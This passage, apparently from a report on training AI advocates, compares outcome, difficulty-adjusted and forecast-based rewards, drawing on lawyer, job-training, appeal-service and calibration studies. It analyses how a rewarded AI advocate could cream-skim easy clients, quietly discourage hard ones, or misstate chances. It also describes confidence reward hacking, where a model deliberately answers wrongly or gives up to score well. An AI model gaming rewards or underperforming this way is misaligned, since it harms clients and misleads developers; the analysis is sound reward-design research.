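An advocate can influence an adjudicator without saying anything false. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, says Claimable sends some letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the insurer's appeals department. This may get a wrongful denial the attention it deserves, but it may also persuade an insurer to pay a doubtful claim to avoid bad publicity. An outcome reward would credit both results equally. To prevent invented sources, Claimable restricts its software to a curated set of medical studies, insurance law, earlier appeals and clinical policies, but this doesn't cover the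 patient's history, much of which the patient supplies.

### Contingency-fee lawyers

Lawyers who work for a contingency fee take a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the client loses, so their reward has long depended on the money they recover. Herbert Kritzer, a political scientist, surveyed about 500 of them in Wisconsin. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think You Know Lawyers?* (1997) reports that they accepted an average of 46% of the potential clients who contacted them. The least selective group accepted 52% and the most selective 10%, and lawyers who heard from more people were more selective.

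Kritzer attributes much of this to the fee. It doesn't pay a lawyer to take a case that lacks merit, will probably lose, or will bring in less than hourly work would. Being turned away spares someone with a hopeless claim a loss, but it leaves someone with a sound but small claim without that lawyer. The acceptance rates don't show how many people were in each group, and they come from lawyers' own reports in one state in the 1990s.

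The example shows how the fee can exclude clients who ought to file. Suppose a lawyer keeps a third of the 10 units and spends 2 units of time on each case. The expected fee is about 2.7 units for a strong client and 1.3 for a middling one, so the lawyer takes only the strong clients. Kritzer's gatekeepers screen cases because their time is expensive. If software cut the work to 0.1 units, even a weak client's expected fee of about 0.17 would cover it. An AI advocate rewarded in the same way would have little reason to turn anyone away, and could easily encourage too many claims.

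Screening benefits clients when it is accurate. A lawyer's refusal is also visible, so the client knows to try somebody else. Clients whose AI advocate tells them they have no case may not realise that it had an incentive to say so.

### Job-training programmes

Researchers have studied job-training programmes more thoroughly, because governments have paid these programmes by results for decades. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which began in 1982, local centres could earn bonuses of as much as 20 to 30% of their regular budgets if enough trainees had jobs and good wages when they left or 13 weeks later. Critics expected cream-skimming, another name for case selection. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, define it as choosing people who help a centre meet its short-run targets rather than those expected to benefit most in the long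 run.

Heckman and colleagues used an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centres, which had randomly given some accepted applicants access to training and refused it to others for 18 months. They compared the two groups' earnings at each point in the distribution, assuming that people would keep the same earnings rank with or without training. For women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile and then roughly constant up to the 90th. The pattern for men was less even. They found few clear differences in benefit by education, work history or welfare receipt. They conclude that cream-skimming had only small effects on efficiency, and that objections to it have to rest on fairness.

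That conclusion depends on the benefits being similar. If job training adds about the same amount to most people's earnings, who gets the places makes little difference to the total. In the mix of 1,000, the benefits differ widely, and dropping the middling clients gives up 31% of the best available total. Finding out whether real grievances are more like the example or like job training would take evidence from outside the training data.

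The centres did not always select applicants as critics expected. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, despite the incentive to do the opposite. An estimate from Tennessee is more consistent with the critics' view. It implies that the share placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had entered at random. Heckman and colleagues caution that comparisons with everyone eligible reflect both the staff's choices and people's own decisions about whether to apply.

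Staff could not take the centres' bonuses as personal pay, so caseworkers who preferred to help the neediest lost little by doing so. An AI advocate's reward, by contrast, changes its behaviour directly. It will favour needy clients only if its developers or its earlier training have given it a tendency to do so, and the outcome reward may gradually remove that tendency.

The more worrying result for outcome rewards is that trainees' early jobs and wages had almost no correlation with the long-run benefit of training, and some of the relationships were negative. One likely reason is that training can lead people into further study, which lowers their earnings at first. The early result of a grievance can also differ from its long-run benefit, for example if an employee wins reinstatement but finds the workplace unbearable and leaves within months.

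Incentives can improve the service as well as distort it. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) compared states with stronger and weaker incentives under the same Act. Stronger incentives drew in people with more work experience, which the study interprets partly as cream-skimming, but also increased the value that training added.

The Dutch government went further and moved many providers from contracts that paid about half the fee up front to contracts that paid only for placements. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, followed roughly 244,000 unemployed and disabled clients assigned to private providers between 2002 and 2005. They compared how outcomes changed over time in groups that moved to the new contracts and groups that did not. The new contracts raised job placement by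 about 2 percentage points, from an average of around a third. The gain was in jobs lasting 6 to 12 months, with no increase in longer ones.

Koning and Heinrich also looked for "parking", in which a provider accepts hard-to-place clients and then does little for them. They could not observe the effort spent on each client, so they tested for parking indirectly. If staff concentrate on the easiest clients, those who find jobs should find them sooner. Overall, search times changed no more than the higher placement rate alone would explain. Among disabled clients, successful searches became nearly a fifth shorter, while the placement rate did not clearly improve. They interpret this as probable parking in the groups that were most expensive and risky to serve.

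Dutch providers could also send clients back, but they risked losing future contracts if they returned too many, and they sent back only 1 to 3%. Another 12 to 16% never started the programme for other reasons, such as finding a job first. Among disabled clients, this share rose by 5.5 percentage points under the new contracts. Koning and Heinrich suspect that providers may have discouraged some of these clients, who were recorded as not starting for their own reasons. If an AI advocate discouraged a client, the transcript would similarly show the client deciding not to proceed.

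### What appeal services advertise

US health-insurance appeals show how hard outcome figures are to interpret. When Claimable (2024) launched its service, it reported an 80% success rate in a pilot, "1.6x more than average", but did not give the number of cases. Claimable (2026) puts its rate above 80% "across established conditions". A day before that announcement, Bloomberg gave a figure of about three in four, according to PYMNTS. Claimable's chief executive, Warris Bokhari, has given 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* and over 85%, from hundreds of appeals, in IBTimes UK's *Claimable*.

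Counterforce Health, a rival whose AI drafts appeals free for patients, has reported a smaller advantage. GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* puts the company's approval rate at over 50%, compared with 40% for all appeals. CareYaya, which shares a co-founder, Neal Shah, with Counterforce, gives the rate as 70% in *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*. All of these are the companies' own claims.

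Figures for appeals in general, published by the health-policy organisation KFF, vary widely. The first row below comes from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), the 2025 figures from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and the last row from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, all by KFF. Prior authorisation is the insurer's approval before treatment. Marketplace plans are policies that people buy under the Affordable Care Act, Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the programme mainly for older people.

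| Type of denial | Year | Share of appeals that overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, after treatment | 2024 | 34% |
| Marketplace, prior authorisation | 2025 | 43% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation | 2025 | 47% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2025 | 67% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 80.7% |

The 2024 Medicare Advantage figure includes partial reversals, and the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. A service that handled only Medicare Advantage appeals could have advertised a success rate of about 80% in 2024 without improving its letters. Rates differ even more between insurers. In 2025, Health Care Service Corporation overturned 16% of appealed Marketplace denials, while Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials.

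Other estimates of the average also differ. IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim?* cites a survey by the political scientist Miranda Yaver, which found that 52% of people who appealed had won. Shah told the HealthWell Foundation (2026) that up to 75% of appealed denials end in approval. His own service's 70% would show no advantage over that average.

Claimable's cases are also unlike the average appeal because it chooses which ones to accept. According to its help page, it at first accepted only autoimmune and migraine denials from the previous 180 days. The service now covers more than 85 treatments, many of them drugs, whereas KFF's prior-authorisation figures exclude drugs. Its customers have also sought help, paid a fee of about $40 to $50 or come through a partner, and gathered their records. They may have stronger cases than people who appeal alone, or they may be more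 persistent.

More cases drop out before filing. Claimable reports that just over 70% of the patients referred to it submit an appeal. If 80% of those appeals succeed, about 56 of every 100 referred patients get their treatment approved. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 30 or so who didn't appeal had weak cases, got tired of the forms or resolved the problem another way.

None of this shows that the tools are ineffective. Well-organised letters with the right medical evidence probably win some appeals that would otherwise fail. To measure how many, a company could randomly give half the patients who pass its eligibility check its own letter and the other half a standard one. Failing that, it could compare its appeals with others for the same drug, insurer and reason for denial.

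The same problem can arise during training. In *Revealed*, Claimable's chief AI officer, Veigulis, explains that the company's AI learns patterns in successful appeals and applies them to new ones. He does not say whether the system adjusts for how strong each case was. Suppose one insurer wrongly denies a migraine drug so often that almost any appeal succeeds, and the letters for it happen to open with a long account of the patient's pain. A system that learned only from successful letters could treat long openings as a reason appeals succeed.

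### Correcting for the mix of cases

A developer can remove much of the incentive to select easy cases by adjusting rewards for case difficulty. The US training programme used a regression to adjust each centre's targets for local economic conditions and the characteristics of its trainees. Koning and Heinrich suggest adjusting for client mix as one way to make hard cases less risky for providers.

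An AI advocate's adjusted reward could be the case result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win probability that a separate model predicts from the facts. For a strong client with a predicted probability of 0.8, a win would earn 0.2 and a loss −0.8. For a weak client with a predicted probability of 0.05, a win would earn 0.95 and a loss −0.05. If the advocate does only as well as the model predicts, its reward averages zero for both groups, so it gains nothing by favouring one over the other.

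The adjustment fails when the advocate learns something that the model doesn't use. Suppose half of the 300 middling clients have a helpful document and a 50% chance of winning, while the other half have no such document and a 30% chance. The model predicts 40% for all of them. By helping only the 150 with documents, the advocate would win 75 cases against a prediction of 60, and score 15 points without improving any letter. The other 150 would lose a total of 135 units by not filing. An advocate that supplies the facts for the prediction could also leave Dana's text message out of the case summary and then use it in the letter.

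Even a perfect adjustment for case difficulty gives the advocate no reason to warn clients with weak claims against filing. The advocate's adjusted reward for these claims averages zero whether or not the clients file, although each client who files loses 2.35 units. Adjusting for difficulty can make a reward for drafting fairer, but a reward for advice on whether to file must count the client's losses.

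A more ambitious remedy is to reward the advocate for improving on what the same client would have achieved alone. Suppose the strong clients would have won 78% of their cases alone and the middling clients 25%, and that with the advocate they win 80% and 40%. The strong clients' win rate is twice as high, but the advocate has added only 4 wins among them, compared with 45 among the middling clients.

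Nobody can observe both results for one client, so the developer needs a comparison group, preferably a randomly assigned one. With 150 middling clients in each half of a trial, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 15-point gain. With 100 strong clients in each half, it is nearly 6 points, too large to detect a 2-point gain. Heckman and colleagues note that such evaluations usually take years and need expensive analysts, so programmes use simple outcomes instead. Rewarding improvement over the expected result could also reward a letter that contains an invented email.

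Counting declined clients in the denominator stops the advocate from raising its win rate by turning people away, but it rewards encouraging every claim, however hopeless. Across all 1,000 people, helping only the strong clients scores 16%, adding the middling ones scores 28%, and getting everyone to file scores 30.5%. Subtracting the cost of each loss and scoring a declined client as 0 turns the measure back into net value, which favours the right group.

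The count has to begin when a person first asks for help, because formal refusals in the Dutch records were rare and did not include most of the people who never started. The count also has to cover eligibility checks and half-finished forms, where an advocate can lose a client before giving any advice.

An advocate that declines a case scores 0 whether or not it was right to decline. If it has stopped advising clients like Dana to file, it will see no rulings in cases like hers, and so no evidence that they could win. A developer could have an independent adviser review a random sample of the people the advocate turned away and help those with good claims to file.

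## Scoring merit forecasts against later rulings

A forecast reward depends only on how well the AI advocate's merit forecast matched the ruling, not on whether the client was pleased or the case was won. The developer has to choose a formula for scoring the forecast. One obvious choice, a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), can reward the advocate for misstating a client's chances. For a middling client, who has a 40% chance of winning, an honest forecast of 0.4 brings an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while a forecast of 0 brings an average penalty of only 0.40. The advocate would therefore learn to tell all 300 middling clients that they were certain to lose.

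### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to misreport, and it is strictly proper if every forecast other than one's true belief has a worse expected score. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is strictly proper. If the true win probability is *p* and the advocate states *f*, its expected score is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

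The forecast has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*), and (*f* − *p*)² is smallest when *f* = *p*. For the middling client, an honest forecast of 40% now scores 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.40 and one of 90% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, so developers use the negative of the Brier score as the reward.

The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The two rules differ most on confident errors, as their penalties for a losing claim show.

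| Stated win probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

When a predicted win turns out to be a loss, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty by less than a quarter but triples the log penalty. The log score therefore gives an advocate a much stronger reason not to promise a client certain victory. It also lets one freak ruling, or one that a clerk recorded wrongly, outweigh many ordinary cases. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9. However, *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, notes that a log score with a floor under the probabilities is no longer exactly proper.

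### Calibration and resolution

Suppose adjudicators ruled on all 1,000 claims in the earlier example. The table compares three ways of forecasting the rulings. For each, the average Brier score is 0.212 plus a term for miscalibration minus a term for resolution, where 0.212 reflects the overall mix of wins and losses.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client's true probability (80%, 40% or 5%) | 0 | 0.084 | 0.128 |
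| 30.5% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.212 |
| 90% for everyone | 0.354 | 0 | 0.566 |

An advocate that tells every client they have a 30.5% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, because 305 of the 1,000 clients win. But the forecast is useless to an individual client, because it is the same for someone with a 5% chance as for someone with an 80% chance. Since 30.5% is above the 23% filing threshold, every client would file, and the weak group would lose the same 1,175 units as under the flattering advocate.

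An advocate can also score poorly despite good resolution. Suppose it gives strong clients 95%, middling ones 70% and weak ones 40%. It ranks the groups perfectly, but its Brier score is about 0.22, slightly worse than if it gave everyone 30.5%. A developer could repair this advocate by checking past rulings and replacing each "40%" with "5%". No such adjustment would help an advocate that gives everyone the same number, because it doesn't distinguish between clients.

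### Flattery and hard cases

Telling a weak client that they have a 60% chance instead of 5% adds 0.55², or about 0.30, to the expected penalty, however pleased the client is. Understating a strong client's chances raises the penalty in the same way, so the advocate has no reason to lower expectations. It would have one if it were trained on ratings that clients give after the ruling. Telling the middling clients 90% instead of 40% would double the advocate's average penalty, but would not change a reward for net value.

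When the advocate is scored on its forecasts, a weak client no longer puts it at a disadvantage. Well-founded forecasts of 5% and 95% have the same expected Brier score, 0.0475, so recognising a hopeless claim gives as good a score as recognising a winning one. Uncertain cases worsen the score. If the advocate could choose which clients counted, it would avoid the middling group and improve its average from 0.128 to 0.080 without forecasting any better. The remedy is to score it on every client who asks, including those it would prefer to turn away.

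The advocate could also decline to give a number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tried two penalties for missing forecasts, the maximum of 1 and a softer 0.25, which is the same as the penalty for a forecast of 50%. Even under the softer penalty, an honest forecaster gains nothing by withholding a forecast, because its expected penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), is never more than 0.25. An overconfident advocate might still do better by giving no forecast.

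All of this depends on three conditions:

- The developer scores every forecast, although clients who never file get no ruling.
- The ruling is informative about merit. If a manager rejects every grievance, the best forecast is 0% for everyone, whatever the merits.
- The forecaster can't affect the ruling. An advocate that has forecast 5% could otherwise improve its score by writing a bad letter.

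### Rewarding confidence in an answer

The best-known experiment with this kind of reward concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked models for an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

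reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, reporting *p* as the confidence gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. They ran a similar experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested both models on other datasets. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each band.

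| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same dataset | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same field | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

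The Brier term made confidence much more reliable with little or no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence barely helped, lowering its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The larger errors on unfamiliar datasets suggest that an AI advocate trained on parking appeals might be badly calibrated on disability benefits.

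An outside test found a smaller benefit. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, applied the same reward to three other models to compare it with their own method. The trained models' average calibration error across four datasets was between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.17 to 0.26 for the untrained models. The comparison is imperfect because they inferred the untrained models' confidence from how often repeated answers agreed, instead of asking for a number. They also found that one of the trained models stated quite different confidence in responses that gave the same answer. An advocate with that fault might, on identical facts, tell Dana 40% in one conversation and 60% in the next.

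### Confidence reward hacking

A model that reports confidence in its own answer can make low confidence accurate by deliberately answering wrongly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If the reward is the Brier term alone, a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

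Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the reward is large enough relative to the confidence penalty. Doubling the Brier term in the formula above makes the expected reward *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model can then do better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which earns 0. With an ordinary log penalty, giving up earns more whenever the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

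Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, under each reward. These are its accuracies on their version of HotpotQA, in which they removed two paragraphs at random. The questions are easy if both relevant paragraphs remain and hard if neither does.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
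| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy did not fall much under the reward from Damani and colleagues. Under the double Brier term, it fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up selectively. The double term barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. The algebra shows when a model can increase its reward by giving up, but not whether training will lead it to do so.

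### Forecasting outside events

Dana's employer decides whether her grievance succeeds, so an advocate that only forecasts the ruling can't make a low forecast come true by answering badly. A Brier reward therefore doesn't need a correctness term to keep the forecasts honest. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model on about 50,000 questions that need a written answer, with a reward for accuracy plus a Brier term, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score alone. On hard written questions, where confidence is low, the Brier score alone barely rewards a correct answer. The accuracy term adds an incentive to attempt them, and the model trained with it answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

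The uncertainty also differs, because a mathematics problem has a fixed answer and a better model could in principle reach full confidence on every problem. A manager who has not yet read Dana's letter may decide either way, so even a perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score above zero.

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B directly on the outcomes of outside events. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news stories between July 2024 and January 2026, on subjects such as tariffs, elections and inflation, each with a deadline 7 to 90 days away. They gave the model only articles from before a cutoff date. A separate system determined the answer from later articles, without access to the forecast. They trained the model on 7,076 questions under several proper scoring rules and tested it on the other 965.

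| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained on log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |

The ranking column gives the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen event that happened above one that didn't. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, forecasting 28.5% for every event would have given a Brier score of about 0.204. Training on the Brier score more than doubled the model's lead over that simple forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039. The difference between the two trained models is too small to show which scoring rule is better, especially since the main comparison used one training run for each.

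Unlike an outcome reward, this method lets a developer compare several answers for the same client. A forecast that nobody acts on doesn't change the ruling, so the developer can score any number of forecasts against it. Turtel and colleagues generated eight responses to each question, scored them all against the same result, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A developer who did the same with grievances would compare each forecast for Dana only with other forecasts for Dana, so training would not reward the advocate for favouring clients whose cases are easier to predict.

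Even with a proper scoring rule, the details of training can reward the wrong forecast. The standard version of this method takes the difference between each response's score and its group's average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose a client has a 40% chance of winning and the advocate generates two forecasts, 40% and 10%. If the client loses, the 10% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.15. If the client wins, the 40% forecast is better by 0.45. Weighted by the true chances, the honest forecast is better by 0.09. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 10% forecast earns more reward on average because the client loses more often than not. Turtel and colleagues left out this step and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. *AlphaBet* proves that a penalty for badly formatted answers is harmless, provided it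 is zero for every valid forecast.

A model may also have seen the answers already. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that resolved questions can appear in a model's pretraining data and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. For an AI advocate, that means testing on cases adjudicators have not yet decided, since tribunals publish many of their past rulings. Accuracy on news topics such as tariffs doesn't establish accuracy on grievances, because a news forecaster can read public reporting, while an advocate may have only the client's story.

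### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

Lawyers' own forecasts provide a human standard for comparison. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues recruited lawyers across the US who had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case and gave the probability of meeting or exceeding it. The researchers telephoned the lawyers after their cases were due to end. They got usable results from only 481 of the 859 lawyers who began, mainly because many trials had been postponed.

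On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goals, and 57% met them. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs, whose position is closest to an AI advocate's, were more overconfident. They gave themselves a 65% chance, and 52% succeeded. Lawyers for civil defendants also gave themselves a 65% chance, but 63% succeeded.

The averages hide both underconfidence and overconfidence. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average forecast of 27%, but about 48% of them succeeded. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that those who were 86 to 100% confident met their goals only 70% of the time. The forecasts therefore had some resolution, but much less than their wide range suggests.

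Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as overconfident as the rest. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers may stay overconfident because they need to appear confident. If so, that need is a human version of the approval reward. Lawyers may also misremember their goals. In follow-up calls, 66% said they had met their goals, but 57% had met the goals they originally gave. Someone who revises a goal afterwards will learn little from missing it. A forecast reward avoids this problem by scoring the recorded forecast against the recorded ruling.

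These results measure more than skill at forecasting rulings, because the lawyers chose the case and the goal, could influence the result by working harder, and settled 59% of the cases out of court. The results still suggest that an AI advocate's forecasts could be imperfect and compare well with a professional's. They also show that calibration alone is a poor target, since a lawyer who said 57% about every case would have been perfectly calibrated.

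### Reasons, costs and options

A calibrated probability is not useful advice by itself. If Dana hears only "40%", she doesn't know what is wrong with her case, what it would cost to pursue, or whether she has a better option. An advocate doesn't learn to tell her any of this by being rewarded for its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues scored only the final probability, so a model could reach a good forecast through bad reasoning. It might give Dana 40% because her employer upholds 40% of grievances, without noticing that her case depends on one date.

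The number still lets a client weigh the costs and options. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of recovering £2,000 and would lose £50 worth of time if the claim failed. Filing is worth 0.4 × £2,000 − 0.6 × £50 = £770 on average, so an offer of £1,000 is worth taking. If the advocate had said 90%, filing would have seemed worth £1,795, and the client would probably have refused the offer. Lawyers' forecasts inform the same decisions. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues list whether to take on a client, what a case is worth, and whether to settle or go to trial.

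The Brier score measures the loss from bad filing decisions. Suppose each client files when the forecast *f* exceeds their own threshold *t*. On a scale where the gain from winning and the loss from losing add up to 1, a client loses *t* by filing a losing claim and forgoes 1 − *t* by not filing a winning one. If clients' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is *f*²/2 when the claim would lose and (1 − *f*)²/2 when it would win, which is half the Brier score in each case.

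Real thresholds may not be spread evenly. An internal grievance costs little, so many clients will care more about the difference between 1% and 5% than between 60% and 70%. A developer can choose a proper scoring rule that puts more weight on low probabilities. Turtel and colleagues tried one, Beta(2,8), and its overall results were close to those of the Brier score.

Training should reward an AI advocate's reasons separately from its probability estimates. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before they gave a probability. Their average confidence was 64%, the same as the other lawyers', and they were no better calibrated overall. But reasons can help a client decide what to do next. The most common first reason concerned the facts of the case, including problems with the evidence, which a client can sometimes fix. About a quarter cited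 the judge or jury, which are usually outside the client's control. It would help Dana to know that her chances depend on proving when she resigned, and that a text message might prove it.

An advocate could put that into numbers by giving her one forecast with the message and one without it. The developer could use her ruling to score only the forecast whose condition was met, but could check both kinds across many clients.

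Many disputes also have more than two possible results, such as a full award, a partial one or a settlement. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give several answers, each with its own confidence, in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. On a medical dataset where patients could have several plausible diagnoses, on average 77% of the model's three diagnoses were correct, compared with 65% when a single-answer model made three separate attempts. But the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

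Some clients will prefer words to percentages. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Brier score to train models to state their confidence as a number, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The words separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words of models trained by other methods, but slightly less well than the percentages did. An advocate could use both, as long as it records the percentage, because "low" could mean 5% to the advocate and 30% to the client, and those lead to different decisions about filing.

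## What rulings measure and how well they can be predicted

Rewarding an AI advocate for accurate forecasts trains it to predict rulings. How much this helps a client depends on how predictable rulings are and how often adjudicators uphold claims that ought to succeed.

### Forecasting lawsuits before they end

The best evidence on predictability comes from US civil courts. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026) used 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 cases in the federal and state courts of 12 states. At each filing, its model estimated the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

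To keep hindsight out of the forecasts, the researchers removed the document that recorded each case's result and everything else filed on or after that date. The model could compare a case only with cases that had ended before that case began. The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right for 45%. When the model gave a win more than a 90% chance, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses the figure was 95%. But only about one document in twenty received a win or loss forecast above 90%.

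Tort cases were the most predictable, employment cases were in the middle, and property, intellectual-property and business disputes were the least predictable. When the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell to 54%, so an advocate that forecasts well in one forum may do worse in another. The outcome categories are also rough, because a "loss" includes procedural dismissals and even some private settlements that the court file records only as a dismissal.

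### Why more information helped mainly in clear cases

Lera and colleagues also trained a simpler model on basic facts such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case. The full model added the text of the filings, the results of similar earlier cases, and the records of the judge and law firms. These additions raised overall accuracy only from 58% to 61%.

They measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three outcomes are equally likely. They sorted the documents into fifteen groups by the entropy of the full model's forecasts. In the most certain group, the two models disagreed on only 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of the disagreements. In the least certain group, they disagreed on 45%, and the simpler model was right slightly more often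 than the full model.

A likely reason is that the full model relies most on how similar earlier cases ended. Those outcomes are nearly all the same in clear cases but mixed in hard ones, where finding more similar cases only confirms that the outcome is uncertain. The sorting also explains part of the pattern, because a well-calibrated model will be right in most disagreements when it assigns one outcome a high probability, and in few when it assigns each outcome a probability of about a third. Sorting the documents by the simpler model's uncertainty would have been a fairer test.

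We can't tell from the data whether hard cases are uncertain because the law leaves them open or because the court file lacks the decisive evidence. An AI advocate needs to know which, because it can ask for missing evidence, such as Dana's text message, which wouldn't be in any court file until somebody filed it. If the law leaves the case open, more questions to the client won't improve the forecast much, and 40% may be the best anyone can do.

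Useful questions may improve the score very little. Suppose the advocate learns which of the 300 middling clients have a helpful document, and so forecasts a 50% chance for half of them and 30% for the other half. The average Brier score across all 1,000 clients falls only from 0.128 to 0.125, and everyone in the group should still file. The information matters more for settlement, because filing is worth 3.5 units to a client with a 50% chance and 0.9 to one with a 30% chance.

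Waiting for more filings may not make a case easier to predict. Among cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated. The cases that lasted longest were already harder to predict at the first filing.

### Predicting from text written after the decision

Many studies of legal prediction report strong results, but they often give the model text that nobody had when a forecast would have been useful. Researchers can easily get published judgments but rarely claim forms or evidence. Medvedeva and McBride argued in 2023 that relatively few studies strictly predict future judgments. The rest classify cases that courts have already decided, using the judgment itself or the facts as the court found them.

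If Dana won at a tribunal, the judgment might state as fact that she gave notice on 2 July. Before the hearing, that date is the whole dispute, so a model that is given it as an established fact already has most of the answer.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leakage in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the judgment by a language model. In about a quarter of the test claims, human annotators found language that gave away the result, and most models did better on those claims.

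The researchers then had a language model look for revealing phrases, such as "claimant failed to", among the 5,000 three-word phrases their best model used, and it picked 200. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, gives each outcome (win, loss or other) equal weight, and has a maximum of 1.

| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model trained on all phrases | 0.623 |
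| Same model, with the 200 phrases hidden only during testing | 0.609 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Model trained only on the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| Specialists in employment law, with the same summaries | about 0.51 |

A model that saw only the revealing phrases beat the specialists, who were law PhD students, so its lead is not evidence of better legal judgment. Watson and colleagues find the third row somewhat reassuring, because removing the phrases before training barely reduced performance.

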